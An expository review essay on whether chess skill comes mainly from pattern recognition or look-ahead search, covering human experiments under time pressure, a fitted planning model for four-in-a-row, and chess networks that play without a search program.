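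Gobet and Simon also had better evidence than Holding about what players store. Chunks seem to include their location on the board, because when Pertti Saariluoma swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered far fewer of the pieces that had moved. This weakens Holding's suggestion that about 2,500 chunks might be enough, which assumed that players could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Verbal knowledge also seems to matter less than Holding supposed. Occupying players with a spoken task hardly affects their recall, while a task that uses visual imagery reduces it by more than two thirds.

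SEEK is also too vague to test properly. Holding suggested that masters playing fast chess quickly identify a goal and then search around it, but he did not explain how they identify the goal. Chunking theory at least offers a mechanism for this. The one player whom psychologists have followed for years does not fit SEEK well either. Charness tested him twice, nine years apart, and between the tests his rating rose from about 1600 to just over 2400. In the second test he considered fewer candidate moves and decided faster, but he did not search more deeply or more widely.

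His recall, however, was already nearly perfect at the first test, so it could barely improve as his rating rose by 800 points. His chunks had grown larger, but his recall score alone would have shown little of his improvement. This supports Holding's main point that a memory score is a poor guide to how well someone chooses moves. Holding and a colleague had also found that stronger players chose better moves even in partly random positions that they remembered no better than weaker players did.

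Gobet and Simon answered that a memory test of the position on the board misses the patterns a player recognises later, in the positions they imagine. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the recall task less informative. If the patterns that matter may appear several plies into a line, neither good nor poor recall of the position on the board can show whether a player uses them.

Gobet and Simon's answer to another objection has a similar gap. Holding had pointed out that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that players can infer from the pawn structure where the other pieces belong, and cited chess manuals and players' spoken comments. This evidence shows that players think about pawns, but not that the chunks they reveal in a recall test are the ones that bring moves to mind.

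A year before the reply appeared, Gobet had brought the two positions closer together. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) describes a computer model in which templates help a player search. They let the player store information quickly, restore parts of the imagined board as it fades, and explore types of position as well as single moves. The model accounts for stronger players' slightly greater average search depth. A large store of patterns may therefore be a sign that a player can search well, rather than that the player does without search.

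### The equivalent test for a network

A chess network receives the whole board each time it chooses a move, so asking it to rebuild the position would not measure its skill. The recall task tests skill in people because they cannot hold 25 separate pieces in mind and have to rely on their knowledge of chess.

The nearest equivalent for a network is a probe for a feature that the input does not state directly. In the knight puzzle, a researcher might train a probe to detect whether a white piece covers g8, the king's escape square. A successful probe would show that the network organises the board in a way useful for chess. But it would not distinguish a recogniser from a planner, because a recogniser needs this information as part of the pattern that triggers the knight move, and a planner needs it to work out that the king cannot escape.

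An intervention that changed only this feature would not distinguish a recogniser from a planner. If the researcher altered the network's activity so that g8 appeared to be free, both might give up the knight move. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look in the network's activity for something that is not yet on the board, such as the rook's arrival on h4 two plies later, and test whether the choice of the knight move depends on it.

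## How much of a master's strength survives without time to think?

Recognition takes a few seconds at most, while search takes longer because a player has to imagine moves one after another. Researchers can therefore test which matters more by taking away most of a player's thinking time and measuring how much worse the moves become. If masters are strong mainly because they recognise more patterns, their play should get only slightly worse, and weaker players should suffer more because they know fewer patterns. Masters' play should get much worse if their strength comes mainly from better search.

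Chess players regularly compete at different speeds, so we can compare how well they play with more and less time to think. In a standard tournament game, each player has about three minutes per move on average. In blitz chess, each player usually has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move over forty moves.

### Masters who seemed to lose little

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall published an early comparison of blitz and slower play in 1988. Klein is known for the recognition-primed decision model, in which the first option experienced people consider is usually workable. Three masters and three class B players played both blitz games and games with 90 minutes for 40 moves. The class B players chose worse moves in blitz, while the masters' moves seemed as good as in the slower games.

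Six players are too few to settle much, but how the researchers measured move quality is a bigger problem. They relied on expert judgement to grade the moves, and in the slower games the grades did not separate the masters from the class B players, even though the difference in their ratings implied that the masters would win almost every game. A measure that misses such a large difference in skill could also miss a decline in the masters' play.

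In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon used game results instead of graded moves. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had played several matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong players at once. At three minutes per move, six opponents would leave him about 30 seconds for each board. His results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary play. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop and concluded that recognition contributes much more than look-ahead to skill at the highest level.

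Their critics, including the philosopher Barbara Montero, thought Kasparov's 104-point rating drop was substantial. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that it would have taken him from first in the world to about sixtieth. By the usual Elo formula, the unhurried Kasparov should score about 65 per cent of the points against the hurried one.

Both descriptions are accurate because they use different baselines. Kasparov was about 1,050 points stronger than a typical class B player, and he kept roughly 90 per cent of that advantage. He was 150 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2600, and he kept about a third of that advantage. Recognition could therefore explain most of the gap between a champion and a club player, while slower thinking could still explain much of the gap between a champion and other grandmasters.

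The figure is also uncertain. Lassiter (2000) commented on Gobet and Simon's paper in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*, and they replied with results from four more matches. With these included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, according to *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003). That reduces the drop to 68 points, but the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Besides having less time, a player in a simultaneous match also has to keep switching between games.

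Burns looked at many more players in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, a 2004 analysis of three samples of blitz tournaments. He predicted that if fast processes account for much of the variation in skill, players who are strong at normal speed should also be strong at blitz. He also predicted that if blitz restricts search, it should narrow the differences between players, but less so at higher levels of skill. The data supported both predictions. Players' ranks in blitz accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variation in their ranks by normal rating, although blitz gave them less than 5 per cent of the normal time.

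These percentages correspond to very high correlations, 0.8 to 0.9. But a correlation measures how well players keep their order, not how much strength they lose. If every player became 300 points weaker in blitz, their order would not change and the correlation would be perfect. The correlation would also be high if the players who search best with plenty of time also search best when rushed. Burns's second result suggests that search matters, because the differences between weaker players shrank when they had less time for it. Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* presented his findings as evidence that masters rely on lightning-fast intuition at both speeds, but Burns called search "undoubtedly important".

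### Grandmasters make more mistakes when they hurry

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to measure how much worse grandmasters play with less time. They took games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both rapid and blindfold games. The rapid games allowed less than 30 seconds per move on average, and the blindfold games, in which players could not see the position, were about as fast. Chabris and Hearst compared these with standard games between the same players. They generally counted a move as a blunder if a strong chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. Pawns are the usual unit for such ratings, and a one-pawn advantage is already considerable at this level.

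The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in standard games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The difference between rapid and blindfold games was not reliable, but the increase over standard games held when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger blunders. They took this increase as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search.

In an unpublished reply, Gobet used the same figures to defend that view. The players had less than a sixth of their normal time, yet they made only 36.5 per cent more blunders. If search were the key to their skill, and the number of positions searched were proportional to thinking time, he would expect a larger increase. He also objected that the statistics treated every move as independent, although one blunder may lead to another. He added that a few players could have made most of the blunders. Counting blunders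 may also miss much of what matters, since top players often lose by accumulating small errors.

Gobet's argument about the size of the increase is weaker than it looks, because a sixfold cut in positions does not mean a sixfold cut in depth. If a player considers b moves at every ply, reducing the number of positions by a factor of k reduces search depth by log k / log b plies. When k is 6, a player who considers all 30 legal moves would lose only about half a ply, while one who considers two would lose about 2.6. Even a player who only searched might therefore make only slightly more blunders. Gobet accepts that no one can tell whether 36.5 per cent is a lot without a quantitative prediction or the blunder rates of weaker players for comparison.

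In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld and colleagues compared players of different strengths to test whether strong players rely more on fast processes than weak ones do. If so, a higher rating should matter at least as much in fast games. But they found that ratings predicted results less well as games got faster. This is compatible with Burns's high correlations, since ratings can become less predictive and still predict results well. The finding suggests that time pressure hurts stronger players more, but it could also arise because everyone blunders more often in fast games. That would give chance more influence on who wins, whatever kind of thinking the players have had to give up.

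The most careful comparison of the same grandmasters at two speeds is the first of two studies that Vidulich and Tsang published in April 2026. They used the 1998 and 1999 tournaments in Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, where many of the players in the main event also played in a blitz tournament. The sample contains 20 grandmasters with an average rating of 2671, eight of them in the world's top ten. They matched each standard game with a blitz game between the same two players, which gave them 104 pairs.

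They used the chess program Fritz to compare each move with the best one available, excluding known opening moves and forced mates. Unlike Chabris and Hearst, they counted any move even slightly worse than the best as a blunder. Multiplying the share of moves that were blunders by the average size of a blunder gives the average loss per move, in pawns.

| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
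| Share of moves that were blunders | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average size of a blunder | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, all players | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Average loss per move, winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average loss per move, losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Eighteen of the 20 grandmasters lost more per move in blitz than in standard games. The average player in a blitz game lost about as much per move as the losing player in a standard game, so the decline was large enough to matter in competition. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that fast intuition cannot be the primary basis of expertise.

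The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The grandmasters had one twenty-fourth of their normal time and their average loss roughly doubled, so Gobet could make the same argument about these figures as he did about the earlier ones. Vidulich and Tsang included no weaker players, so their results don't show whether grandmasters lose more or less than others do. Their results do show that the world's best players play worse with less time, which Calderwood's three masters apparently did not.

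### World champions short of time

Players also have to hurry in standard games when they run short of time. In their second study, Vidulich and Tsang examined eleven world championship matches involving seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and another hour for each further 16. Published match reports recorded how much time the players had used after every move, usually in whole minutes.

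The champions played their openings quickly, then spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20. By moves 36 to 40 they were spending less than two minutes per move. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21, the first for which Vidulich and Tsang had full data, to move 40. After they reached move 40 and received more time, they slowed down and their losses fell sharply.

This comparison keeps the players and the match the same. But players run short of time partly because the position is difficult, which would also lead to more mistakes. Some games end around move 40, so the later moves come from a different set of games. Players in that period also often adjourned after about five hours, close to move 40, and analysed the position overnight, so some of the improvement may come from that analysis.

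The fastest moves give better evidence. Vidulich and Tsang called a move fast if the record showed no minutes spent on it. For most of the game, the champions lost less on fast moves than on slow ones, presumably because they moved quickly when the right move was clear. Moves 36 to 40 were the exception. About a third of these moves were fast, more than at any time since the first five moves, and the average loss on them rose steeply. Fast moves were also worse when the player had five minutes or less left before the time control.

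Choosing to move fast is therefore different from being forced to by the clock. The champions could often tell when a position did not need thought, and they played worse when they had no time to think about the ones that did. Comparing all fast moves with all slow ones would have wrongly suggested that thinking makes moves worse.

The longer the champions thought, the more often they blundered, but the smaller their blunders were. Blunders on fast moves averaged more than a pawn. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that slow thinking in difficult positions prevents the most serious errors, but the kind of position could also produce this pattern. When a player has to recapture a piece, the right move is obvious and almost any other move loses a lot. In a quiet but complicated position, several moves may be nearly equal, so small errors are common however long the player thinks.

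### Counting backwards while choosing a move

A second way to restrict search is to occupy players' working memory without reducing their time. Working memory is the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Players who search use it to keep track of the imagined position, the lines they have already examined and how each one ended. If recognition is automatic, it should use much less working memory than search does.

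Holding's *Counting backward during chess move choice* (1989) tested 16 club players rated between 1550 and 2141. They had three minutes for each of four positions and wrote down the lines they considered while looking for the best move. In two of the positions, they also had to count backwards by threes from a number such as 574. Both with and without counting, they moved the pieces as they analysed in half of the trials and had to imagine the moves in the rest.

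Counting made the players examine fewer moves and branches and shortened their longest lines. Holding's index of move quality, based mainly on a published analysis of the games, fell from 7.75 to 3.88. Two players of expert strength gave away their queens. Some players could not keep counting at the required speed and slowed down or caught up in bursts between stretches of analysis, so steady counting might have hurt their play even more.

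Counting interfered with the stronger players too. The stronger half seemed to examine more moves than the weaker half when they were not counting, and about the same number when they were, although this contrast was not statistically reliable by itself. Holding argued that choosing a move by pattern recognition should be nearly automatic and should therefore withstand such interference, particularly in strong players. He concluded that players choose moves by some other process.

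The task favoured that conclusion because Holding told players to consider several continuations and write them down, which required search even from someone who would normally have played the first good move that came to mind. The experiment also does not show that counting left recognition intact. A player doing subtraction may look at less of the board and miss a familiar pattern, or may recognise it and forget the move it suggested.

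Moving the pieces did not reliably lead players to better moves either. It should have spared them from picturing each new position, and they did follow somewhat longer lines, but they examined fewer alternatives. They also counted more slowly while moving the pieces, which suggests that handling them took up attention too.

Other experiments have tried to separate the parts of working memory, and Saariluoma (2001) summarises their consistent results in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*. Repeating words, which occupies the part that rehearses speech, has little or no effect on players' performance on chess tasks. Performance drops substantially when another task occupies visual imagery or the central executive, which directs attention and coordinates the other parts.

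This suggests that players work with something like an image of the board and need attention to do so, which fits search in the "mind's eye". But visual tasks also impair recall of a briefly shown position, which involves almost no search, so the interference must affect perception or memory as well. In experiments on choosing moves, such tasks have impaired weak and strong players about equally. This is evidence against the idea that masters have made the process automatic, and also against Holding's suggestion that the tasks impair masters more.

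### How much search fits into a few seconds

The argument that strong blitz play reflects pattern recognition assumes that blitz leaves no time to search. Chang and Lane challenge this assumption in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016). They examined how players rated 1600 to 1699 and players rated 2300 to 2397 divided their time in blitz games. Both groups, especially the stronger one, spent considerable time on selected moves. The stronger players blundered less often, and refuting their blunders tended to require deeper calculation. One would expect this if they were also calculating, and getting the shorter lines right.

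A player who averages 7.5 seconds per move can still think for much longer on some moves. If a player with five minutes makes ten opening moves in one second each and 20 routine moves in three seconds each, 230 seconds remain for the other ten moves, or 23 seconds each. The grandmaster whom Campitelli and Gobet recorded in a difficult middlegame named about 16 positions a minute while thinking aloud. At that rate, 23 seconds is enough for a line of six plies, twice the length of the knight combination, and silent thought may well be faster.

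Brain recordings from tasks outside chess suggest that search could be much faster. Kuperwajs and colleagues review studies in which patterns linked to successive steps of a simulated sequence followed each other after only 40 to 200 milliseconds. Other studies found a slower process, closer to the conscious experience of planning, that took about 800 milliseconds per step. In 7.5 seconds, the slower process could cover nine steps and the faster one between 37 and 187. The tasks were much simpler than chess, and researchers do not know whether the two processes do the same job, so these figures show only that a limit of a few seconds need not rule out search.

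Players can also think while the opponent's clock is running. A player who correctly predicts the opponent's move may already have worked out a reply and can play it instantly. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that they cannot tell such a reply from an intuitive one in their data. They propose having people play against a computer that moves immediately, which would remove the chance to think during the opponent's turn. Players could still prepare for likely replies before moving, but they would have to use their own time.

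In the world championship data, this hidden thinking would make some planned moves look intuitive. In his simultaneous matches, Kasparov might have returned to a board with an idea from his previous visit. Retained strength is therefore evidence for recognition only to the extent that researchers know how much the players still searched.

### What extra time gives a player

The decline in strength in blitz is ambiguous too, because it shows that more thinking improves moves but not that the thinking is search. Extra time allows more search, but a player might also use it to look at a neglected part of the board, recognise a pattern there and reconsider the position without following any line. The player can also check whether a piece is undefended, or make fewer careless mistakes.

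Records of players thinking aloud narrow the possible explanations somewhat, since they show players following lines of moves and, in Moxley's experiment, improving on their first idea. But in Chase and Simon's theory, recognition suggests the moves at every step of such a line, so a player with less time has fewer chances to recognise something. The theory therefore predicts worse play under time pressure, even though it explains skill mainly by recognition.

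Gobet makes this point against Chabris and Hearst, who had written as if recognition only supplied the first candidate moves and search did the rest. In SEARCH, his computer model from 1997, recognition also supplies moves during the search. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, 85 per cent of the moves the model generates while looking ahead come from stored patterns (62 per cent from templates and 23 per cent from smaller chunks), and the other 15 per cent come from general rules of thumb. Taking away the model's time would therefore stop both recognition and search.

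Both camps can therefore accept most of the data. They agree that grandmasters play worse when they hurry but still play very well, and that strong players use both processes. Vidulich and Tsang say that experts rely on intuition unless they have to deliberate, and Gobet would have little reason to object. The camps disagree about which process is the primary basis of skill, and a change in error rate cannot settle that as long as each camp is free to decide afterwards whether the change was large or small.

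Chabris and Hearst thought the argument over which process dominates was "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless". Gobet disagreed, and proposed experiments that give players additional knowledge and measure how much search it replaces, as computer scientists had already done with chess programs. He also hoped that models could make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. SEARCH might be such a model, because it assigns a time to each mental operation and could in principle predict how much worse people play with less time. But Gobet's reply does not use it to calculate how many more blunders a grandmaster should make with a sixth of the usual time.

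## Can planning depth be estimated from moves and thinking times?

Psychologists have built the kind of testable model Gobet wanted, but for four-in-a-row, a much simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, far too many to memorise, but its important patterns are few enough to list. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a search program to people's moves and used it to estimate how many plies ahead each person planned.

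### A program that searches and overlooks things

The program begins with a quick score for a position, which plays the same part as the estimate v(s) in the formula for limited search. It counts four patterns for each player: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three pieces, and four. The first three count only if the player still has room to complete a line of four. The program also measures how close each player's pieces are to the centre. If higher scores favour Black, the score of position s is:

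V(s) = w₀ × (Black's centre score − White's centre score) + Σ wᵢ × (c_B × Black's count of pattern i − c_W × White's count of pattern i) + noise

Each w is the weight of a feature. The factor c equals a constant C for the player to move and 1 for the opponent, because a player with three in a row can win immediately on their own turn, but the opponent can block it on theirs. The noise is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the program does not always choose the same move in the same position.

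The program then improves these scores by best-first search, which always extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. In an example from van Opheusden and colleagues, Black has two candidate moves, here called A and B.

1. The program scores the position after A at 2.3 and the position after B at 1.8. A looks better, so the principal variation consists of A alone and is one ply long.
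2. The program extends A with three possible replies by White, which score 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the lowest, so the value of A falls to 0.3. B, at 1.8, is now the better move, and the principal variation consists of B alone.
3. The program extends B next. The example stops here, but suppose White's best reply to B scores 1.1. B is still better than A, and the principal variation is now two plies long: B and White's reply.

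The program plays A if it stops after the first step and B if it takes another. Moves can carry information about search because the program has to search longer to match a person who keeps choosing moves like B, which look good only after some search.

After each step, the program stops with a fixed probability. It also prunes, discarding any move that scores worse than the best alternative by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 4, it would drop White's replies at 4.8 and 5.2 and never return to them. Pruning saves work, but it can discard a move that looks bad at first and wins later, like the knight sacrifice in the chess puzzle.

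The program also omits some patterns at random before each move, to imitate lapses of attention. Suppose the reply at 0.3 scored so low because it gave White three in a row. If the program omitted that pattern, the reply would look harmless and Black might still play A.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program to a person by simulating its choices in the positions the person had faced and looking for the settings that made the person's actual moves most likely. They then ran the fitted program on 5,482 positions from games between people and called the average length of its principal variation the person's planning depth. This average depends mostly on the stopping probability, so it is really an estimate of how long a program of this kind has to search to choose moves like the person's.

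### Checking the program against people

In games between 40 people with no time limit, the fitted program predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. On a board with 20 empty squares, a random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. But this accuracy does not show that people search as the program does. Stockfish examines far more positions than a person could, yet it predicts 35 to 40 per cent of human moves in chess, according to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025).

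Removing parts of the program gives better evidence. Its predictions became worse when van Opheusden and colleagues removed either the search or the random omissions. Search made the most difference in positions with several reasonable-looking moves. In one of these, the program without search rated a losing move above a drawing move, while the full program rated the drawing move higher. The difference between the two moves appears only after a forced sequence of ten plies.

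The program was fitted to people's moves, but it also predicted how long they thought and where they looked. After the fitting, van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stopped the search early when more search was unlikely to change the program's choice. The size of its search tree then correlated with the time people took over each move, at 0.35 on average. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the program considered matched the squares people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. The match was closest for the next ply, but the researchers could detect it up to seven plies ahead.

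Each of these results has other possible explanations. Players could take longer on hard positions even if they don't spend the time searching, and they may look at a square because a piece there would complete a pattern, not because they are imagining a move to it. But a theory without search would have to explain the moves, the times and the eye movements together, which is harder than explaining the moves alone.

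### What improves with practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, for three and a half hours in total. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points, enough to score 63 per cent against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, and estimate that slightly worse evaluation lowered ratings by about 7. These effects total 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained. The estimates for planning and overlooked patterns each have a standard error of more than ten points, so it is unclear which contributed more.

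The researchers found a similar improvement outside the laboratory, among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. The table gives approximate changes, mostly calculated from the trends that van Opheusden and colleagues report. Evaluation quality is the correlation between the program's quick scores and the results of perfect play.

| | Laboratory, first to fifth session | App, first to fifth block of 20 games |
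|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +90 | +90 |
| Planning depth (plies) | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Share of patterns overlooked (percentage points) | −5 | −2 |
| Evaluation quality | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Only the app users' evaluation improved, perhaps because it was poorer than the laboratory players' to begin with. Estimated planning depth rose in both groups, although players did not take longer over their moves.

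Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition made this possible. They showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had done the training and 19 who had never played, then asked them to rebuild the positions. The trained players left out fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong. In one position, 84 per cent of them correctly rebuilt a row of three, against 42 per cent of the novices. If practice helps players take in important patterns faster, they can judge more positions per second and so search deeper in the same time, but the experiment does not test whether faster recognition leads to deeper search.

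The proposal is close to Gobet's own model, in which stored patterns help a player search. In *Searching for answers*, a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the four-in-a-row study a contribution to the debate over pattern recognition and search, and describe the game as new and relatively simple. Chess masters have had years to learn patterns that a beginner would never notice, while the trained four-in-a-row players had practised for a few hours with patterns that are obvious from the rules. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of such features to contribute more to expertise in chess than in four-in-a-row.

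### More time, deeper search, no better play

If planning depth measures how much people compute, it should fall when they have less time. To test this, van Opheusden and colleagues had another 30 people play with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, which varied from game to game. Estimated depth was about 0.6 plies greater at 20 seconds than at 5, an increase they had predicted. But the players' results did not improve with more time, even though the computer opponents chose their moves the same way under every limit.

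Based on the fitted program, the explanation may be that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper. This is possible, but it would be odd for extra time to make people less attentive. The changes in depth and in oversights are also both estimated from the same moves. A long search with many oversights and a shorter one with fewer might lead to moves of similar quality, so the fit has to distinguish them by finer details of which moves people chose. The test therefore supports the depth measure less strongly than it would have if people had also played better.

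### How literally to take a depth of five plies

Most of the estimates are between four and six plies, which is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies of planning found. The estimate was nearly five plies even for people with only five seconds per move.

It is hard to believe that people consciously search as much as such estimates imply. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024) cites the study's average of 636 search steps per move for experienced players. At 40 milliseconds per step, the fastest rate in the brain recordings described earlier, those steps would take about 25 seconds, and the program also scores every legal move at each step.

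Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons not to take the estimated depth literally. The noise in the scores builds up along each line, so the program plans the first few plies fairly precisely and the later ones only loosely. The program also stops at random, often searching on after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people are better at knowing when to stop. The early-stopping rule lowers the estimated depth by an amount that depends on how readily the program stops, which researchers cannot determine from moves alone.

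A different model can also give a very different estimate of depth. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Before playing, people estimated how likely each side was to win. A model that looks only one step ahead and simulates a few games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their estimates, while a version of the four-in-a-row program that searches about five plies deep accounted for 65 per cent. The one-step model also generally captured the moves people made in their first games.

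Yet the trained four-in-a-row players had an estimated depth of around five plies in their first session. The two results need not conflict, because judging a game's fairness is a different task from choosing a move, and players may start planning further ahead after just half an hour of practice. But the results make it risky to compare depth estimates from different models.

The evidence that planning depth increases with skill is better than the evidence for any particular number of plies. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried many variations of their program, changing how it searches, prunes or scores positions. In each of the 22 versions for which they could calculate a depth, stronger players searched deeper.

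### Thinking longer where it helps

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, nobody has yet built a comparable model of how people plan in chess. One obstacle is the quick score, because the patterns that matter are much harder to list in chess. Russek and colleagues therefore asked whether players think longer in positions where search would improve their move, a question that does not require such a model.

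They call the improvement the benefit, or value, of computation. For each position, they used Stockfish to find the move it would choose after searching one ply and the best move it could find with a search of about 15 plies. They then used the deep search to judge both moves:

Value of computation = U(deep move) − U(shallow move)

Here U is the player's chance of winning after the move, from 0 to 1. If both searches choose the same move, the value is zero. In one of their examples, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, but the deep search finds that this leaves the king open to a rook sacrifice and checkmate. The value is therefore high. In the knight puzzle, if a shallow search chose a quiet move with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a deep search found the forced mate, the value would be 0.4.

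Russek and colleagues calculated this value for positions from about 12.5 million games on Lichess, leaving out the opening moves. Players thought longer when the value was higher, at all 11 speeds of play. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on positions with a value of 0.4 than on those with a value of zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The link was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. It remained when the researchers replaced the shallow search with a network trained to imitate lower-rated players, so the result is not simply due to Stockfish choosing moves more like a strong player's.

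A player can't know what a search will find before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated the expected value of searching, which is high when several moves look close and their true quality is uncertain. In one endgame, a particular king move scores only slightly higher than the alternatives in a shallow search, and a deep search shows that it is the only move that stops the opponent's plan. The deeper search doesn't change the choice, but a sensible player would still want to check. Expected value predicted thinking times better than the original measure did, and players thought longer when expected value was high, even where the actual value was zero.

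They also measured how much using up time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. The chance falls at an increasing rate as more time is used, especially when little is left. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would spend more time on more valuable searches, though not in direct proportion, and would take longer in games with longer time limits. People did both. But the ideal player would also speed up steadily as the clock ran down, whereas people were slowest in the middle of the game.

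These results show that players are fairly good at knowing when to think, but not how far ahead they looked. A player has to sense that a position is difficult before analysing it, and may do so by recognising danger signs such as an exposed king. The expected value of thinking is highest when the choice is close, and people take longer over close choices in many tasks that require no planning. A player who only compared the appeal of familiar moves might therefore slow down in many of the same positions. Russek and colleagues make no claim about how players decide when to think, or what they do with the time.

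### Moves that look more planned than they are

A depth estimate can help tell planning from pattern recognition only if deep search and good habits lead to different moves. Suppose someone trains a network to copy the moves of a six-ply search in four-in-a-row. The fitting procedure uses only the positions and the moves chosen in them, so a network that matched the search's move probabilities exactly would receive the same depth estimate, even if it had only learned which moves go with which patterns.

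Conversely, a player can produce a search tree and then ignore most of it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row and collected the moves and replies the models wrote down before choosing. These formed a visible search tree, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer one. The trees' maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies.

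Chen and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting the chosen move from the tree. For all 13 language models they could analyse, a method that scored only the positions one ply ahead predicted moves better than one that passed values back from deeper positions. In van Opheusden's human data, the version with search had predicted moves better. The fitting method can therefore detect shallow choices as well as deep ones, at least when the tree is known. Chen and colleagues point out that the depths are not directly comparable, because the models' depths come from written text and the humans' from a fitted program.

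We have more reason to believe that people searched when playing four-in-a-row than that a network making the same moves did. The laboratory players had only a few hours of practice, so they could not have stored good moves for most positions, and their thinking times and eye movements were also consistent with search. A chess network may have learned from a search program's analysis, and because its forward pass has a fixed number of steps, we can't tell from its response time whether it looks ahead.

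## Does a chess network look ahead when it plays without a search program?

Psychologists can only make it harder for people to search, but researchers can remove a chess program's search entirely and let the network choose moves alone. The network might still look ahead internally, so its remaining strength, like that of a person playing blitz chess, is not necessarily due to pattern recognition alone.

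### Learning from Stockfish's answers

The best-known network of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, about 24 years of computing for a single copy of Stockfish.

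The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It has 16 layers, which process the input one after another, and 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. During a game, the researchers run the network once for every legal move and play the move with the highest prediction.

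Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if it found every move of the solution. It solved 95.4 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised most of the answers, but it could still have relied on pattern recognition.

The network also had some odd weaknesses. Its input does not include earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any. In one game, a smaller version chose a forced mate in nine plies over one in five. A chess master who analysed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

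The training data are a simpler explanation for the drifting than the lack of a plan. Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced mate the same value, 100 per cent, so the network was not trained to prefer shorter mates. They worked around this by having Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent. The version that played on Lichess therefore had some help from a search program, though only in games it was already winning.

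### How much strength needs a search program?

The network's rating of 2895 comes from fast games against people. Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit when the network drifts. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups of players may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) describe such networks as playing at master strength, not grandmaster strength. They point out that nobody has tested one in games at classical speed, and that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings.

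Tournaments between programs give a better idea of what the search program adds. The table combines results from Ruoss and colleagues with results from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which ties its ratings to the same scale. AlphaZero is an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Chessformer is a newer design that Monroe and colleagues used to train a network for Leela.

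| Program | One forward pass per turn | One pass per legal move | With a search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| DeepMind's network | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | – |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per turn | – | – | 2935 |

AlphaZero and the older Leela network searched for only 400 steps per turn, but this added several hundred rating points. The new Chessformer network is about as strong without a search program as AlphaZero was with one. With a single pass per turn, it also outperforms DeepMind's network while using less than a fiftieth of the computation.

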